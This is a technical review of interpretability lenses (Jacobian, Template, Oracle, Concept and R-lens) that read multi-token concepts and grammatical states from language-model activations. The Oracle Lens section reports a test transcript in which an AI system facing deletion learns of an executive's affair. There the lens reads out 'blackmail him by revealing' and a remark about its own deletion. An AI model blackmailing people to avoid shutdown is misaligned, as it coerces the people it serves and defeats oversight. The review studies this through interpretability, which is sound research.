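The evidence is stronger for ordinary words than for names. Busigin and Pinter could trace causally how tokens merge into a word because each word also had a single-token version for comparison. They had to leave out words and names that always take several tokens, and they say it is still unknown whether these merge in the same way. For frequent names, erasure and the reproduction experiments make a unified representation likely. For rare names, Morand and colleagues' results are evidence against storage in a single vector, at least in models of the size they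 tested.

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

If a model represents a name as one item, some of its components may process the whole name as a unit. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) looks for attention heads that do this in four models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. It distinguishes token heads, which attend to the next token and copy it, from concept heads, which attend to the last token of a word or name and copy the whole item.

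Disabling concept heads in Llama-2-7B made it worse at translating words and finding synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. With the token heads disabled, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased a passage it was prompted to copy. Llama-3-8B, given a Python loop, wrote shorter code meant to do the same thing. The results were similar in a third model and less clear in Pythia.

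Another experiment tested whether concept heads copy anything language-specific. The researchers recorded the heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They then inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, and the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". The heads had passed on a meaning that the model could express with tokens from another language. This is good evidence that they copy more than a compressed list of the original word's tokens.

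Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the same heads to separate meaning from spelling. Each head has a fixed matrix that determines what it writes into the residual stream when it attends to a vector. They summed the matrices of 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B and applied the sum to vectors from the last tokens of words. After this transformation, Athens − Greece + China was close to Beijing. The closest word was correct for 80 per cent of such analogies, compared with 47 per cent for the untransformed vectors. The same transformation built from token heads was better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural analogies worked with both transformations.

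Keeping only the 256 strongest of 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy, so the relevant information occupies a small part of the space. These transformations come from attention weights, so they offer a way to compare whole words without a token-based metric. The unembedding matrix affects them only indirectly, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on token probabilities. The test was fairly easy, however, since the answer only had to be the closest of the words in that task.

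### Writing a name one token at a time

A single vector for a name does not allow the model to write it in one step. For a name with tokens c₁, …, cₘ, the probability after a text x is

Pr(c₁ … cₘ | x) = Pr(c₁ | x) · Pr(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · Pr(cₘ | x, c₁ … cₘ₋₁).

The first factor is the total probability of all continuations that begin with c₁. Suppose a model will write "Boston", a single token, with probability 0.4, "New York" with 0.35 and "New Orleans" with 0.25. The most likely name is "Boston", but the most likely next token is "New", with probability 0.6. If the probabilities of "New York" and "New Orleans" were swapped, "New" would still have probability 0.6.

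The two cases would then have the same next-token probabilities. If the unembedding matrix has full rank, their final vectors must also be the same, apart from the rescaling before the unembedding, so a token-based length at the last layer cannot distinguish the two cases. Any information about which city will follow must therefore come from earlier layers or earlier positions, or the model must compute it after writing "New".

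Gong and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B with a description of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, to which the answer is "event horizon". At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, but "black" alone does not distinguish a black hole from black coffee. When they added the correct first token to the prompt, their five models completed the intended concept in 89.9 per cent of cases. This result does not show that the earlier vector encoded "black hole", because the model could have inferred "hole" from the prompt once it had "black".

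Feucht and colleagues' method for identifying concept heads provides better evidence. They placed a name such as "waxwing", which has the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", after a series of random tokens, then repeated the random tokens later in the text so that "waxwing" should come next. They recorded each head's output just before "w" and inserted it at the same point in a text where the name had not appeared earlier. Some heads then raised the probability of "ax" after "w", which means information about the second token was available before the first was written. For random sequences, the strongest such effects were at most a third as large.

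In that experiment, the model was copying a name it had already seen. An example from Morand and colleagues suggests that something similar can happen with names that are not in the text. They gave Phi-2 the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark". Their method for writing out names produced "Eiffel Tower" from a last-layer vector near the end of the phrase, where the logit lens showed only "E". This is a single example, and the method, rather than Phi-2, may have supplied part of the name, so methods for reading out such units need their own tests.

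Kaplan and colleagues gave multi-token words their own unembedding vectors. For each word that Llama-2-7B could repeat, they converted the model's internal vector for the word with a linear map learned from existing tokens. They then refined the new vectors in a short training run, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model correctly predicted the new tokens 40.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.7 per cent using vectors averaged from the pieces and refined in the same way. The original model predicted the first pieces of these words 41.3 per cent of the time, an easier task because other words can share a first piece.

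The method worked less well on English Wikipedia, where the model predicted the new tokens 17.1 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent with averaged vectors. In both languages, the internal vectors contained information about the whole word that the average of its tokens' vectors lacked. Llama-2-7B had therefore formed a usable representation of many of these words before the words had their own unembedding vectors.

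## How can a concept of several tokens be read out or given a direction?

Even when a model has merged "black" and "hole" into one internal vector, the unembedding matrix has no row for "black hole" and the Jacobian lens has no direction for it. The obvious substitute is to add or average the directions of the two tokens. But addition ignores order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. It also adds no information. For any residual-stream vector h,

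(j("black") + j("hole")) · h = j("black") · h + j("hole") · h,

so the score of the sum is just the sum of two scores that the lens already provides. A vector for a black sock with a hole in it could score as high as one for a collapsed star.

Gong and colleagues found that averaging identified 23 per cent of split words on Gemma-3-12B, while the direction of the first piece alone identified 29 per cent.

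The Jacobian lens's method for computing a token's direction doesn't work for a phrase like "black hole", because it uses the gradient of the token's logit and a phrase has no logit. The model computes the probability of "hole" only once "black" is in its input, so the gradient of the phrase's probability would require sampling its first tokens, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out.

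### Words as ordered sets of vectors

Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, keep the order by not adding the vectors at all. They represent a word with the tokens w₁, …, wₜ as the matrix

W = (γ(w₁), γ(w₂), …, γ(wₜ)),

whose columns are unembedding vectors. If no column is a weighted sum of the others, W has full rank, and mathematicians call such a sequence of vectors a frame. Gemma 2's tokenizer splits the English verb "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish noun "mitad" ("half") into "mit" and "ad". Adding the vectors would make the two words identical, while their frames have the same columns in opposite orders.

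A concept is then an average of the frames of words that share a meaning. Valois and colleagues took these groups of words from the Open Multilingual WordNet, a linked set of dictionaries that groups words that can mean the same thing, such as "car" and "automobile", into "synsets". In most language models, a method restricted to single tokens would leave out more than 99 per cent of WordNet's entries. With frames, the team could represent over 100,000 concepts.

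Concept frames have been used to guide text generation. At each step, a program takes the model's most likely continuations and chooses the one that best matches a given concept. If the concept is "vegetarian" and the options after "I like" are "beef", "football" and "fruits", it chooses "fruits". This method selects among the model's outputs without changing any internal vector, so it does not test whether the model uses the concept frame.

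To support the framework, they checked whether the token vectors within each word were linearly independent, and found that they were for over 99 per cent of words. This is weak evidence about meaning, because a handful of random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be independent. "Hole black" should therefore pass the test as easily as "black hole". A word can also fail just because the tokenizer uses the same piece twice, which gives W two identical columns.

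Valois and colleagues also argue, incorrectly, that no two token vectors can be parallel, because one token would then be more likely than the other in every context. A token with the vector 2a always has twice the logit of a token with the vector a, so it is more likely when the logits are positive and less likely when they are negative.

The main limitation of a word's frame is that it contains only the vectors of its tokens, so it has no more information than the list of those tokens. The vectors for "err" and "or" need not encode anything about mistakes. The model supplies that meaning when it combines the tokens, a step the frame leaves out. Averaging over many words may recover some of what they have in common.

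### Vectors from passages that lead up to a word

The Template Lens, from an appendix to the study that introduced the Jacobian lens, gets its vectors from the model's own processing. For each word w, Claude writes short passages on varied topics that never use w but end just where w would come next. For "photosynthesis", a passage might end with "Plants turn sunlight into sugar through". Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on these passages and averaged its residual-stream vectors at the last position. They did this for about 12,700 common words and computed

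t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ).

Here μ_w is the average for w, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix over all passages, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The lens reads a vector by taking its dot product with t(w) for each word w on the list.

The inverse covariance matrix adjusts for how much each entry of the vector normally varies. Suppose the residual stream has two independent entries with variances 9 and 1, and passages leading up to w raise them by 3 and 1 on average, which is one standard deviation each. Ignoring λ, t(w) is (3/9, 1/1) = (1/3, 1). The average rise adds 1/3 × 3 = 1 to the score through the first entry and 1 × 1 = 1 through the second, so both count equally.

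There is also a mathematical link to the Jacobian lens. Let g(x) be the probability that w comes next when the residual-stream vector is x. If x has a normal distribution, a result called Stein's lemma says that

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)].

The left side is the average effect of small changes to x on the probability of w, which is roughly what the Jacobian lens measures for a token. The expectation on the right equals Pr(w)(μ_w − μ) if the passages are typical of texts that lead up to w. So t(w) points in the direction of the average gradient. This argument only makes the formula plausible, because real activations are not normally distributed and the next word also depends on vectors at other positions. But the formula contains no unembedding vector and does not depend on the number of tokens in w.

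Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens and the Template Lens on 126 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate concept of one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens performed well on single-token concepts but got sharply worse as the concepts got longer, while the Template Lens performed about equally well at every length. On a prompt where the intermediate concept was "photosynthesis", the Jacobian lens could show only the fragment "phot". On a prompt asking for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the directions of the first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not.

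The Template Lens has some of the tuned lens's problems, since both learn what tends to occur with an upcoming word. In early layers, it sometimes shows the final answer before the intermediate step. A few words came up in many seemingly unrelated transcripts, and Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the list. Even at the last layer, when the model's next word was on the list, the lens ranked it in the top ten only 67 per cent of the time.

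### Phrases that nobody listed

It is feasible to list words but not all phrases, so for the Oracle Lens, Gurnee and colleagues train two additional models. They first train a reconstructor to predict the template vector of any phrase from its text. They then freeze it and use reinforcement learning to train the second model, the oracle, to propose phrases for a given activation. The oracle's reward depends on how closely a nonnegative weighted sum of the phrases' vectors can match the activation.

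On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31 per cent of the variance of held-out activations after whitening. The Jacobian lens's token directions captured less than a tenth of the variance on ordinary text, but the two figures are not comparable because whitening changes how much each direction counts.

The phrases can be much easier to interpret than tokens. When the model read a buggy program, the Oracle Lens produced "delete keys while iterating" and the error message that the bug would cause. Another test used a transcript in which an AI system, due to be wiped, had learned of an executive's affair. At the sign-off of an email, the Jacobian lens showed "black", while the Oracle Lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". At most positions, its phrases predicted the upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar positions they were often comments on the situation.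 At the timestamp of the email announcing the wipe, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the model itself continued the text from such positions, it wrote no such comments.

It is unclear how literally to take a phrase like this. The oracle is rewarded only for how well the phrase's vector helps to rebuild the activation, and the word "deletion" might account for most of the fit. One could test this by replacing "my own" with "its" and checking whether the fit gets worse. Natural language autoencoders train the describing and reconstructing models together, whereas Gurnee and colleagues fix the reconstructor before training the oracle, so they expect fewer invented details. The reconstructor can't adapt to misleading descriptions during the oracle's training, but individual words in a phrase may still be unreliable.

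### Letting the model describe the vector

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no extra models. They insert an activation into a new prompt and have the model describe it in as many tokens as necessary. Kaplan and colleagues used much the same technique to have Llama-2-7B repeat words from a single vector.

The model's description depends on its learned word associations as well as on the vector. If the inserted vector came from a text about a blue banana, for example, the model might describe the banana as "yellow", because bananas usually are. According to Gong and colleagues, *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) showed that familiar word associations can override the information in the vector, and reduced the problem by correcting the model's logits. These methods also return only text, so checking a description by an intervention requires a separate way to turn it back into a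 vector.

### Separating the proposal from the score

Concept Lens, Gong and colleagues' own method, also has the model generate phrases, but does not rely on the model's writing to decide which phrase fits. For the prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth. Concept Lens inserts this prompt into a fixed text about what concept a model will think of when reading it, adds "black" as the first token of that concept, and lets the model complete the phrase. It does this for first tokens from several parts of the lens's ranking and keeps the most likely completions, so "black hole" can become a candidate.

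Each candidate C then needs a vector. The method uses a carrier prompt, which tells the model to remember C and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The sentence about Paris is the same for every candidate, so differences between the vectors at its positions must come from C. Concept Lens combines them as

v(C) = Σₜ αₜ (hₜ(C) − μₜ).

Here hₜ(C) is the residual-stream vector at position t of that sentence, μₜ is the usual vector at that position, and the weights αₜ are non-negative and add up to one. Up to a common factor, the scores of a candidate C and a token y for an activation h are

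score(C) = cos(N(Jh), N(Jv(C))) and score(y) = cos(N(Jh), γ(y)),

where N is the rescaling before the unembedding. Phrases and tokens therefore compete in a single ranking. If v(C) comes from a different layer than h, the method first looks for a vector at h's layer that has nearly the same average effect on the final layer.

Concept Lens takes far less preparation than the lenses that build their vectors in advance. These figures from Gong and colleagues are for Qwen3.6-27B and exclude the compute for the Jacobian lens. An A100-hour is one hour on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

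| | Layers | Preparation | Typical time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 52 | 0.05–0.1 A100-hours | 4.4 seconds |
| Template Lens | 52 | 20–30 A100-hours and $1,500–2,000 for writing passages | 0.56 seconds |
| Oracle Lens | 1 | 2,000–4,000 A100-hours (estimate) | 5.1 seconds |

### Better clues from the early layers

The proposals depend on the lens that supplies the first tokens, and the Jacobian lens often produces nonsense in early layers. In *R-lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) suspected that errors build up as the derivatives pass back through the layers. Like the Jacobian lens, their R-lens gives each token one direction per layer, but it changes how the backward pass treats some operations, following an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation.

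One of these operations is the rescaling x/‖x‖. Making x longer leaves the result unchanged, so the derivative along x is zero, as though x contributed nothing. The R-lens treats ‖x‖ as a constant, so x gets credit for the whole result. Another is the product ab of two quantities that each grow in proportion to x. Doubling x quadruples the product, so the derivative along x is twice the product, and the R-lens halves that derivative. The R-lens also treats the nonlinear activation function in each MLP as multiplication by a fixed number.

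In a question about the capital of the country sushi comes from, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 after the word "sushi", while the Jacobian lens showed it only at layer 14. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the Jacobian lens never showed it at that position. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, provides both lenses for eight models.

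Because of these changes, the R-lens no longer measures the effect of a small step, so its directions have to be tested. Blank and colleagues took 30 questions with an unspoken intermediate and removed each lens's direction for that intermediate. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian or logit lens direction. This supports the claim that the R-lens comes closer to the directions the models use, although 30 questions is a small test.

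### How often the right phrase appears

To test Concept Lens, Gong and colleagues used 2,400 incomplete sentences. Each describes a concept of two to four tokens and has to be completed with a fact about it. They counted a sentence as a success if the concept reached the top ten at any layer in a range fixed beforehand. For comparison, they built their own Template Lens with 38,400 concepts. The table gives averages over their five models, in per cent.

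| | Concept Lens with Jacobian lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right concept among the candidates | 43.5 | 61.7 | 25.7 |
| Right concept in the top ten | 36.6 | 54.5 | 21.7 |
| Top ten if the right concept is supplied | 89.0 | 89.9 | 74.0 |

Most failures occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When Gong and colleagues supplied it, Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens placed it in the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Concept Lens also outperformed the Template Lens because its candidates included the right concept more often. Both methods ranked about 84 per cent of the concepts available to them in the top ten, as dividing the second row by the first shows. Concept Lens did better when the right concept was supplied, but the Template Lens had to rank that concept against 38,400 others, many more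 than Concept Lens proposes. The R-lens helped mainly by providing better first tokens, since it made little difference to the average once the right phrase was supplied.

When the lens misses an expected concept, the model may not have represented it at all, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model could identify the boundary where gravity traps light as the event horizon without first representing a black hole. The results also depended on wording. Gong and colleagues reworded about 1,500 of the items in three ways, each ending with a request to give only the answer. Qwen3-14B's top-ten rate with the Jacobian lens was between 0.3 and 4.2 per cent on the reworded items, compared with 31.5 per cent on the original items, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B still reached at least 30 per cent.

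Since the model is given the original prompt when it proposes phrases, a good candidate could come from the prompt rather than the activation. To test whether the score depends on the activation, Gong and colleagues took pairs of prompts that asked the same question about different concepts and swapped their activations, keeping the candidates and their vectors fixed. The right concept was among the top ten candidates in 61 to 88 per cent of cases before the swap and 1 to 11 per cent after it, so the score does reflect the activation. But even with the correct activation, the right concept came first in only 5 to 13 per cent of cases, so the method is better at narrowing down the options than at choosing one.

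They also compared concepts that share a first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". For 37 pairs, they checked whether each of the two prompts favoured its own concept over the other. Concept Lens got both right in 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model, while guessing would get about nine. Averaging the token vectors got 18 pairs right on Llama-3.1-8B, close to Concept Lens's 22, but only seven on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B. The carrier prompt thus adds information about the whole phrase, but how much it adds beyond the separate tokens varies considerably between models.

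### Exchanging one phrase for another

Once each phrase has a vector, researchers can test whether the model uses that vector. Gong and colleagues removed the original concept's direction from the activations at the end of a prompt and added the direction of the paired prompt's concept. They set the strength by measuring how strongly the new concept was present when the model read the paired prompt, so they did not tune it on the results.

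A swap counted as clean if the new concept's answer entered the top ten and the original answer left it. This happened in 16 to 59 per cent of trials, depending on the model and the lens. Adding only the new direction brought the new answer into the top ten in 20 to 58 per cent of trials, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for random directions of the same strength. Removing only the original direction pushed the original answer out of the top ten in most trials but rarely brought in the new one.

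These results are good evidence that the vectors carry specific information that later layers can use, but weaker evidence that the model normally reaches its answer through the concept. When the model reads a concept's name in the carrier prompt, it may retrieve facts about the concept, including the answer to the question. Adding the vector could then insert that answer along with the concept. The top-ten criterion is also less strict than requiring the new answer to come first, as Gurnee and colleagues did in their two-hop experiments.

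Template vectors produced clean swaps in only 1 to 10 per cent of these trials, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found that such swaps worked about as well for concepts of several tokens as for single tokens. Gong and colleagues used open-weight models instead of Claude, built their own templates and edited the activations differently. Any of these differences could explain the low rate, so it does not show that the Template Lens fails in general.

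### A contradiction that the answer does not mention

The longer phrases can describe situations that have no obvious single word. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two versions of a puzzle, one containing a contradiction. It answered both with "Noor is the youngest". At layer 17, Concept Lens favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the inconsistent version and "youngest person" for the consistent one. In another example, "humour or irony" ranked third when a phrase was sarcastic and 4,930th when the same phrase was sincere.

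Gong and colleagues conclude that the model had detected the contradiction even though its answer gave no sign of it. The readout supports only the weaker claim that the activation resembled one the model has when told to remember that phrase. The two puzzles differ in wording, which could also affect the match. A stronger test would remove the "contradiction" direction while asking the model whether the statements are consistent, and compare the effect on many contradictory and consistent puzzles. If the model then missed contradictions more often but still solved the consistent puzzles, the direction would have a role in the model's answers beyond matching a description.

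### Which parts still depend on tokens?

Concept Lens can also work without the first-token clue. When Gong and colleagues had the model propose phrases from the prompt alone and scored them with the R-lens, the right concept reached the top ten in 47 per cent of cases on average, compared with 54.5 per cent with the clue. Qwen3.6-27B did better without it. But without the clue, the activation does not guide the proposals, so a concept that the prompt does not suggest, such as a hidden aim from the model's training, might never become a candidate unless someone added it by hand.

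The carrier prompt depends on single tokens because Gong and colleagues calibrated it on 300 single-token words. They chose the layer, positions and weights αₜ so that the resulting vectors would agree with the Jacobian lens's directions for those words. The near-perfect accuracy on split words therefore shows that the method reproduces token directions for words it was not calibrated on. It cannot show that v("black hole") is the correct direction, because "black hole" has no token direction to compare it with. Still, the calibration sets only a few weights and background averages, so it can do little to force the vectors of phrases into the pattern of single words.

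A more important limit is that the lens passes both the activation and the candidate vector through J, which averages effects over contexts. The made-up direction for even numbers would contribute nothing to the score, because its effects on "yes" and "no" cancel in the average. This would happen even if someone supplied the phrase "even number", and even though the score uses no unembedding vector for the phrase. The R-lens also averages over contexts and can lose directions in the same way. The Template Lens avoids this because it works directly with the activations, but it can pick up features that merely accompany a word.

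All of these methods also need a word or phrase, and most derive its vector from text in which the phrase appears or is about to appear. For "prompt injection", the Template Lens would use passages that end just before those words, and the carrier prompt would contain them. Either vector might represent the use of the phrase rather than the presence of an attack. To find out, one could estimate another direction from web pages with and without planted instructions, none of which use the term, and check whether the phrase's vector separates those pages as well.

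## Do grammatical states have token directions?

A model has to represent that the subject is plural to choose "walk" over "walks" in "The kids walk the dog", but it does not need the word "plural" to do so. Grammatical number is a state of the sentence, and the token "plural" is a label for that state. A lens readout could reflect a plural subject through higher scores for "walk", "are" and "have", without a higher score for "plural". The score for "plural" could also rise when the subject is not plural, as when someone asks what the word means.

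Grammatical number has an output contrast because token pairs such as "is" and "are", or "runs" and "run", differ in number. Nearly any word can occur inside or outside a relative clause, so no pair of tokens differs only in that respect, and being inside a relative clause therefore has no output contrast.

### One direction for singular and plural verbs

If number has a single steering direction v at the last layer, adding v to the final vector should raise the odds of "are" against "is" and of "run" against "runs". Park and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 and found that the differences between paired words pointed in similar directions for plural nouns and for verb forms, but they took the pairs from the vocabulary, not from sentences.

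*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses Wikipedia sentences with a singular or plural verb to find one direction for grammatical number in the vectors from which GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 predict the verb. It finds this direction with LEACE, a method for removing linearly readable information, and then measures how much information about number the model's predictions lose without it.

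This measurement is difficult because a verb's identity also determines its number. Suppose a model writes only "goes", 70 per cent of the time, and "walk", 30 per cent. Even if an experimenter removes the correct direction for number, the rest of the vector still predicts the verb, and therefore the number. All 0.88 bits of information about number seem to survive, and removing them would require erasing the verb too. Guerner and colleagues avoid this by combining the number component from one text with the rest of the vector from another. In these combinations, the rest of the vector no longer predicts the number component, so any information about number that it still provides must come from the way the model uses it.

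The table gives the results as percentages of the information in the unmodified vectors. It includes a French version of GPT-2 tested on the gender of adjectives.

| | Number, GPT-2 Large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept information lost without the direction | 78 | 76 | 57 |
| Concept information in the direction alone | 52 | 55 | 34 |
| Other information about the next word kept without the direction | 100 | 105 | 95 |

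(A value can exceed 100 because the artificial combinations have a different distribution from natural vectors.) A single direction in Llama 2's 4,096-dimensional space therefore accounts for much of the information about grammatical number in the model's predictions, and removing it does little other damage. By changing the component along this direction, Guerner and colleagues could also partly control whether the models wrote singular or plural verbs, but the same intervention failed for French gender.

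About a fifth to a quarter of the information about number remained after the removal. The model may encode part of it nonlinearly, or LEACE may have found a slightly wrong direction. Tokenization could also contribute, because Guerner and colleagues modified the vector only for the first token of a verb that takes several. If a tokenizer splits a verb into a stem and "s", the singular and plural share their first token, and the model uses the unmodified vector after the stem to choose between them.

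These results concern the position just before the verb. In "The officers that love the skater are nice", the model must also use the structure of the sentence to match the verb to "officers" rather than to the nearer noun, "skater".

### Distances in a parse tree

A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The kids walk the dog", "kids" and "dog" both attach to "walk", and each "the" attaches to its noun. The path from the first "the" to "dog" has three links.

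John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's structural probe, from *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), tests whether a model's vectors encode these distances. It learns one matrix B for all sentences, such that for the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of two words,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j.

Squared distances between word vectors can match distances in a tree exactly. This happens when each link has its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, and each word's vector is the sum of the vectors for the links between it and the main verb. With the links a (walk–kids), b (kids–the), c (walk–dog) and d (dog–the), the first "the" is a + b and "dog" is c. Their squared distance is ‖a + b − c‖² = 3, the number of links between them. A word's depth, the number of links between it and the main verb, is the squared length of its vector.

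When tested on BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, the distances recovered about 80 per cent of the links in human-annotated trees. Linking each word to the next recovers just under half. The vectors of a model trained only to predict words therefore reflected much of a sentence's grammar.

The learned distance is ΔᵀBᵀBΔ, where Δ is the difference between two vectors. The token-based length ΔᵀCov(γ)Δ has the same form, but its matrix comes from the vocabulary, while B is learned from parse trees. Nothing in the vocabulary ties the token-based length to grammar. Distance in a tree is a relation between two positions, so it cannot have a concept direction in the ordinary sense. Depth belongs to a single word, but if the links in the tree have different vectors in different sentences, a fixed direction may not measure it either.

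Like any probe, the structural probe leaves open whether the model uses the information.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses its representation of relative clause boundaries by changing that representation. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The same word appeared in both groups. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All training verbs were in the past tense, where nearly all English verbs have the same singular and plural form, so the classifiers could not rely on agreement.

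The method finds eight classifiers with mutually orthogonal directions. One can then write a vector h as

h = h_N + h₁ + … + h₈,

where h₁ to h₈ are its components along these directions and h_N is the rest. To encode "inside the clause", the experimenters flipped the sign of every component that pointed to "outside", and multiplied all eight by four. They left h_N unchanged.

They applied this to the hidden verb in sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy", where the correct verb is "is". If BERT uses the clause boundary as English grammar requires, changing its representation to place the verb inside the clause should make the verb agree with "officers". In the middle layers of the 12-layer version, this change raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, from about 8 per cent. Encoding the verb as outside the clause lowered that probability by at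 most 2 points, though it was already low. Among sentences that BERT originally got wrong, the reduction was up to 16 points.

The controls make this good evidence that BERT used the boundary. The intervention had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Random eight-dimensional subspaces did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, although less strongly, so part of the representation is shared across types. Classifiers could detect the boundary at every layer, but only changes in the middle layers had the predicted effect. This is another sign that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses what the probe detects.

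An averaged lens could miss the direction for this state because its effects on tokens can cancel out. In "The skater the officers love ___", a shift towards "inside" favours "are". In "The officers that love the skater ___", the same shift should favour "is". If both kinds of sentence were equally common, the average effect on these two tokens would be zero, however much the model relied on the state. The state may still affect other tokens more consistently, for example by making a comma more likely near the end of a clause. BERT is an old model that does not write text from left to right, so a current model might represent the boundary differently.

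### Using a property without naming it

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* separates grammatical states from their labels by changing only the question asked about a passage. In one test, the passage called for an adjective next. When asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the Jacobian lens's top ten anywhere in the passage. When Claude was asked beforehand what part of speech would come next, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. Similarly, "past" was absent while the model continued a passage in the past tense, but appeared when the question was about when the events took place.

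Four more examples covered British or American spelling, register, tone and the number of an upcoming clause. The labels appeared at few or no positions when the model had to predict the next word, but at several when it had to name the property. After a passage with British spelling, the model correctly predicted "colour". The example for number is less convincing, because the model continued the plural clause with "abstained", which has the same form in the singular.

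These tests covered only labels, so they don't show where the model represents the state itself. Another experiment comes closer to showing this. Gurnee and colleagues estimated directions for verb tense, part of speech, capitalisation and programming language from real examples, by subtracting the average vector for texts without the property from the average for texts with it. They then removed the part of each direction that 25 token directions could best reproduce, and used the rest as a probe. With 24 texts per property, they compared the effect of a real example with that of an instruction to imagine the property, such as treating a present-tense sentence as if it were in the past.

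The instruction typically raised the label's score by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one, whereas real examples moved the probe by three to six. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. So the label and the state can each become active without the other.

Much of the probe's signal remains after removing the 25 best-matching token directions, which could have included ordinary past-tense verbs as well as "past". This is more informative than the probe's response to real examples, which is expected because it was built to detect them. However, the experimenters only read the probe and did not steer with it, so the result doesn't show that the model relies on that direction to choose its verb forms.

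### Counting characters to break a line

A model that continues text with fixed-width lines has to track roughly how long the current line is. When Claude did this in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, it broke lines at about the right column, but no number tokens appeared in the readout. When asked for the length of a line, it answered "46", and number tokens appeared at 20 positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and number tokens appeared at still more positions.

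They then replaced the token directions for 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69. The reported length changed to "65" and the first letter to "S", but the line break did not move. The pattern held across eleven passages.

The swap did not change the line break, but this adds little to the evidence from the absence of number tokens, because swapping two tokens that are both nearly absent from a vector hardly changes the vector. The swap in the Spanish passage was a stronger test, because "Spanish" was active there and the model still wrote Spanish afterward.

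Even without number tokens, the quantity a model uses to break lines could have a token direction. Whether to break a line depends on whether the next word fits in the space left. For example, 46 characters nearly fill a line of 50 but not one of 80. Having little space left makes a line break more likely, and the line break is a token, so the model might represent the remaining space partly along that token's direction. A search for number tokens would miss this. The model might also arrange the possible lengths along a curve, as some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and then no single direction would represent the count.

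### Judging grammar without the top tokens

If a model relied on its most active token directions for grammar, removing them should make it worse at recognising grammatical sentences. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at each position and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. Its score stayed at or near its original level, even when the removal covered the widest range of layers. The same removal lowered its translation and summarisation scores well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

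The result is evidence against the idea that grammatical judgement depends on a few strongly active words, but weaker evidence against the idea that it depends on many weakly active ones. A state that slightly raises the scores of a thousand plural verbs might put none of them in the top ten, so the removal would leave most of that state in place. The experimenters also applied the removal only to a chosen range of layers, so the model could have made part of the judgement in the others.

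### Syntactic features in a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoder features offer a broader view, because nobody has to choose the grammatical property in advance. To decide which features belong to the J-space, the set of short non-negative sums of token directions, Gurnee and colleagues used the excess kurtosis of each feature's lens scores,

κ = E[z⁴] − 3,

where z is a token's score after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A normal distribution has κ = 0, and a few extreme scores make κ large.

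They examined a million features from halfway through the model. A feature for numerical limits and ranges had κ = 20.9, higher than about 99.9 per cent of the others. Its top tokens were versions of "limit" in several languages, and it was active on phrases like "strictly positive", where the model was not about to write "limit". Two other features, one for the loop variable in a countdown loop and one for section headers in academic papers, each had κ = 0.3. Their top tokens had no apparent connection to what the features responded to.

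Gurnee and colleagues give examples, but no count, to support their claim that syntax and bookkeeping dominate the low end of the κ scale. Even if the claim is true, most syntactic features could still have higher κ.

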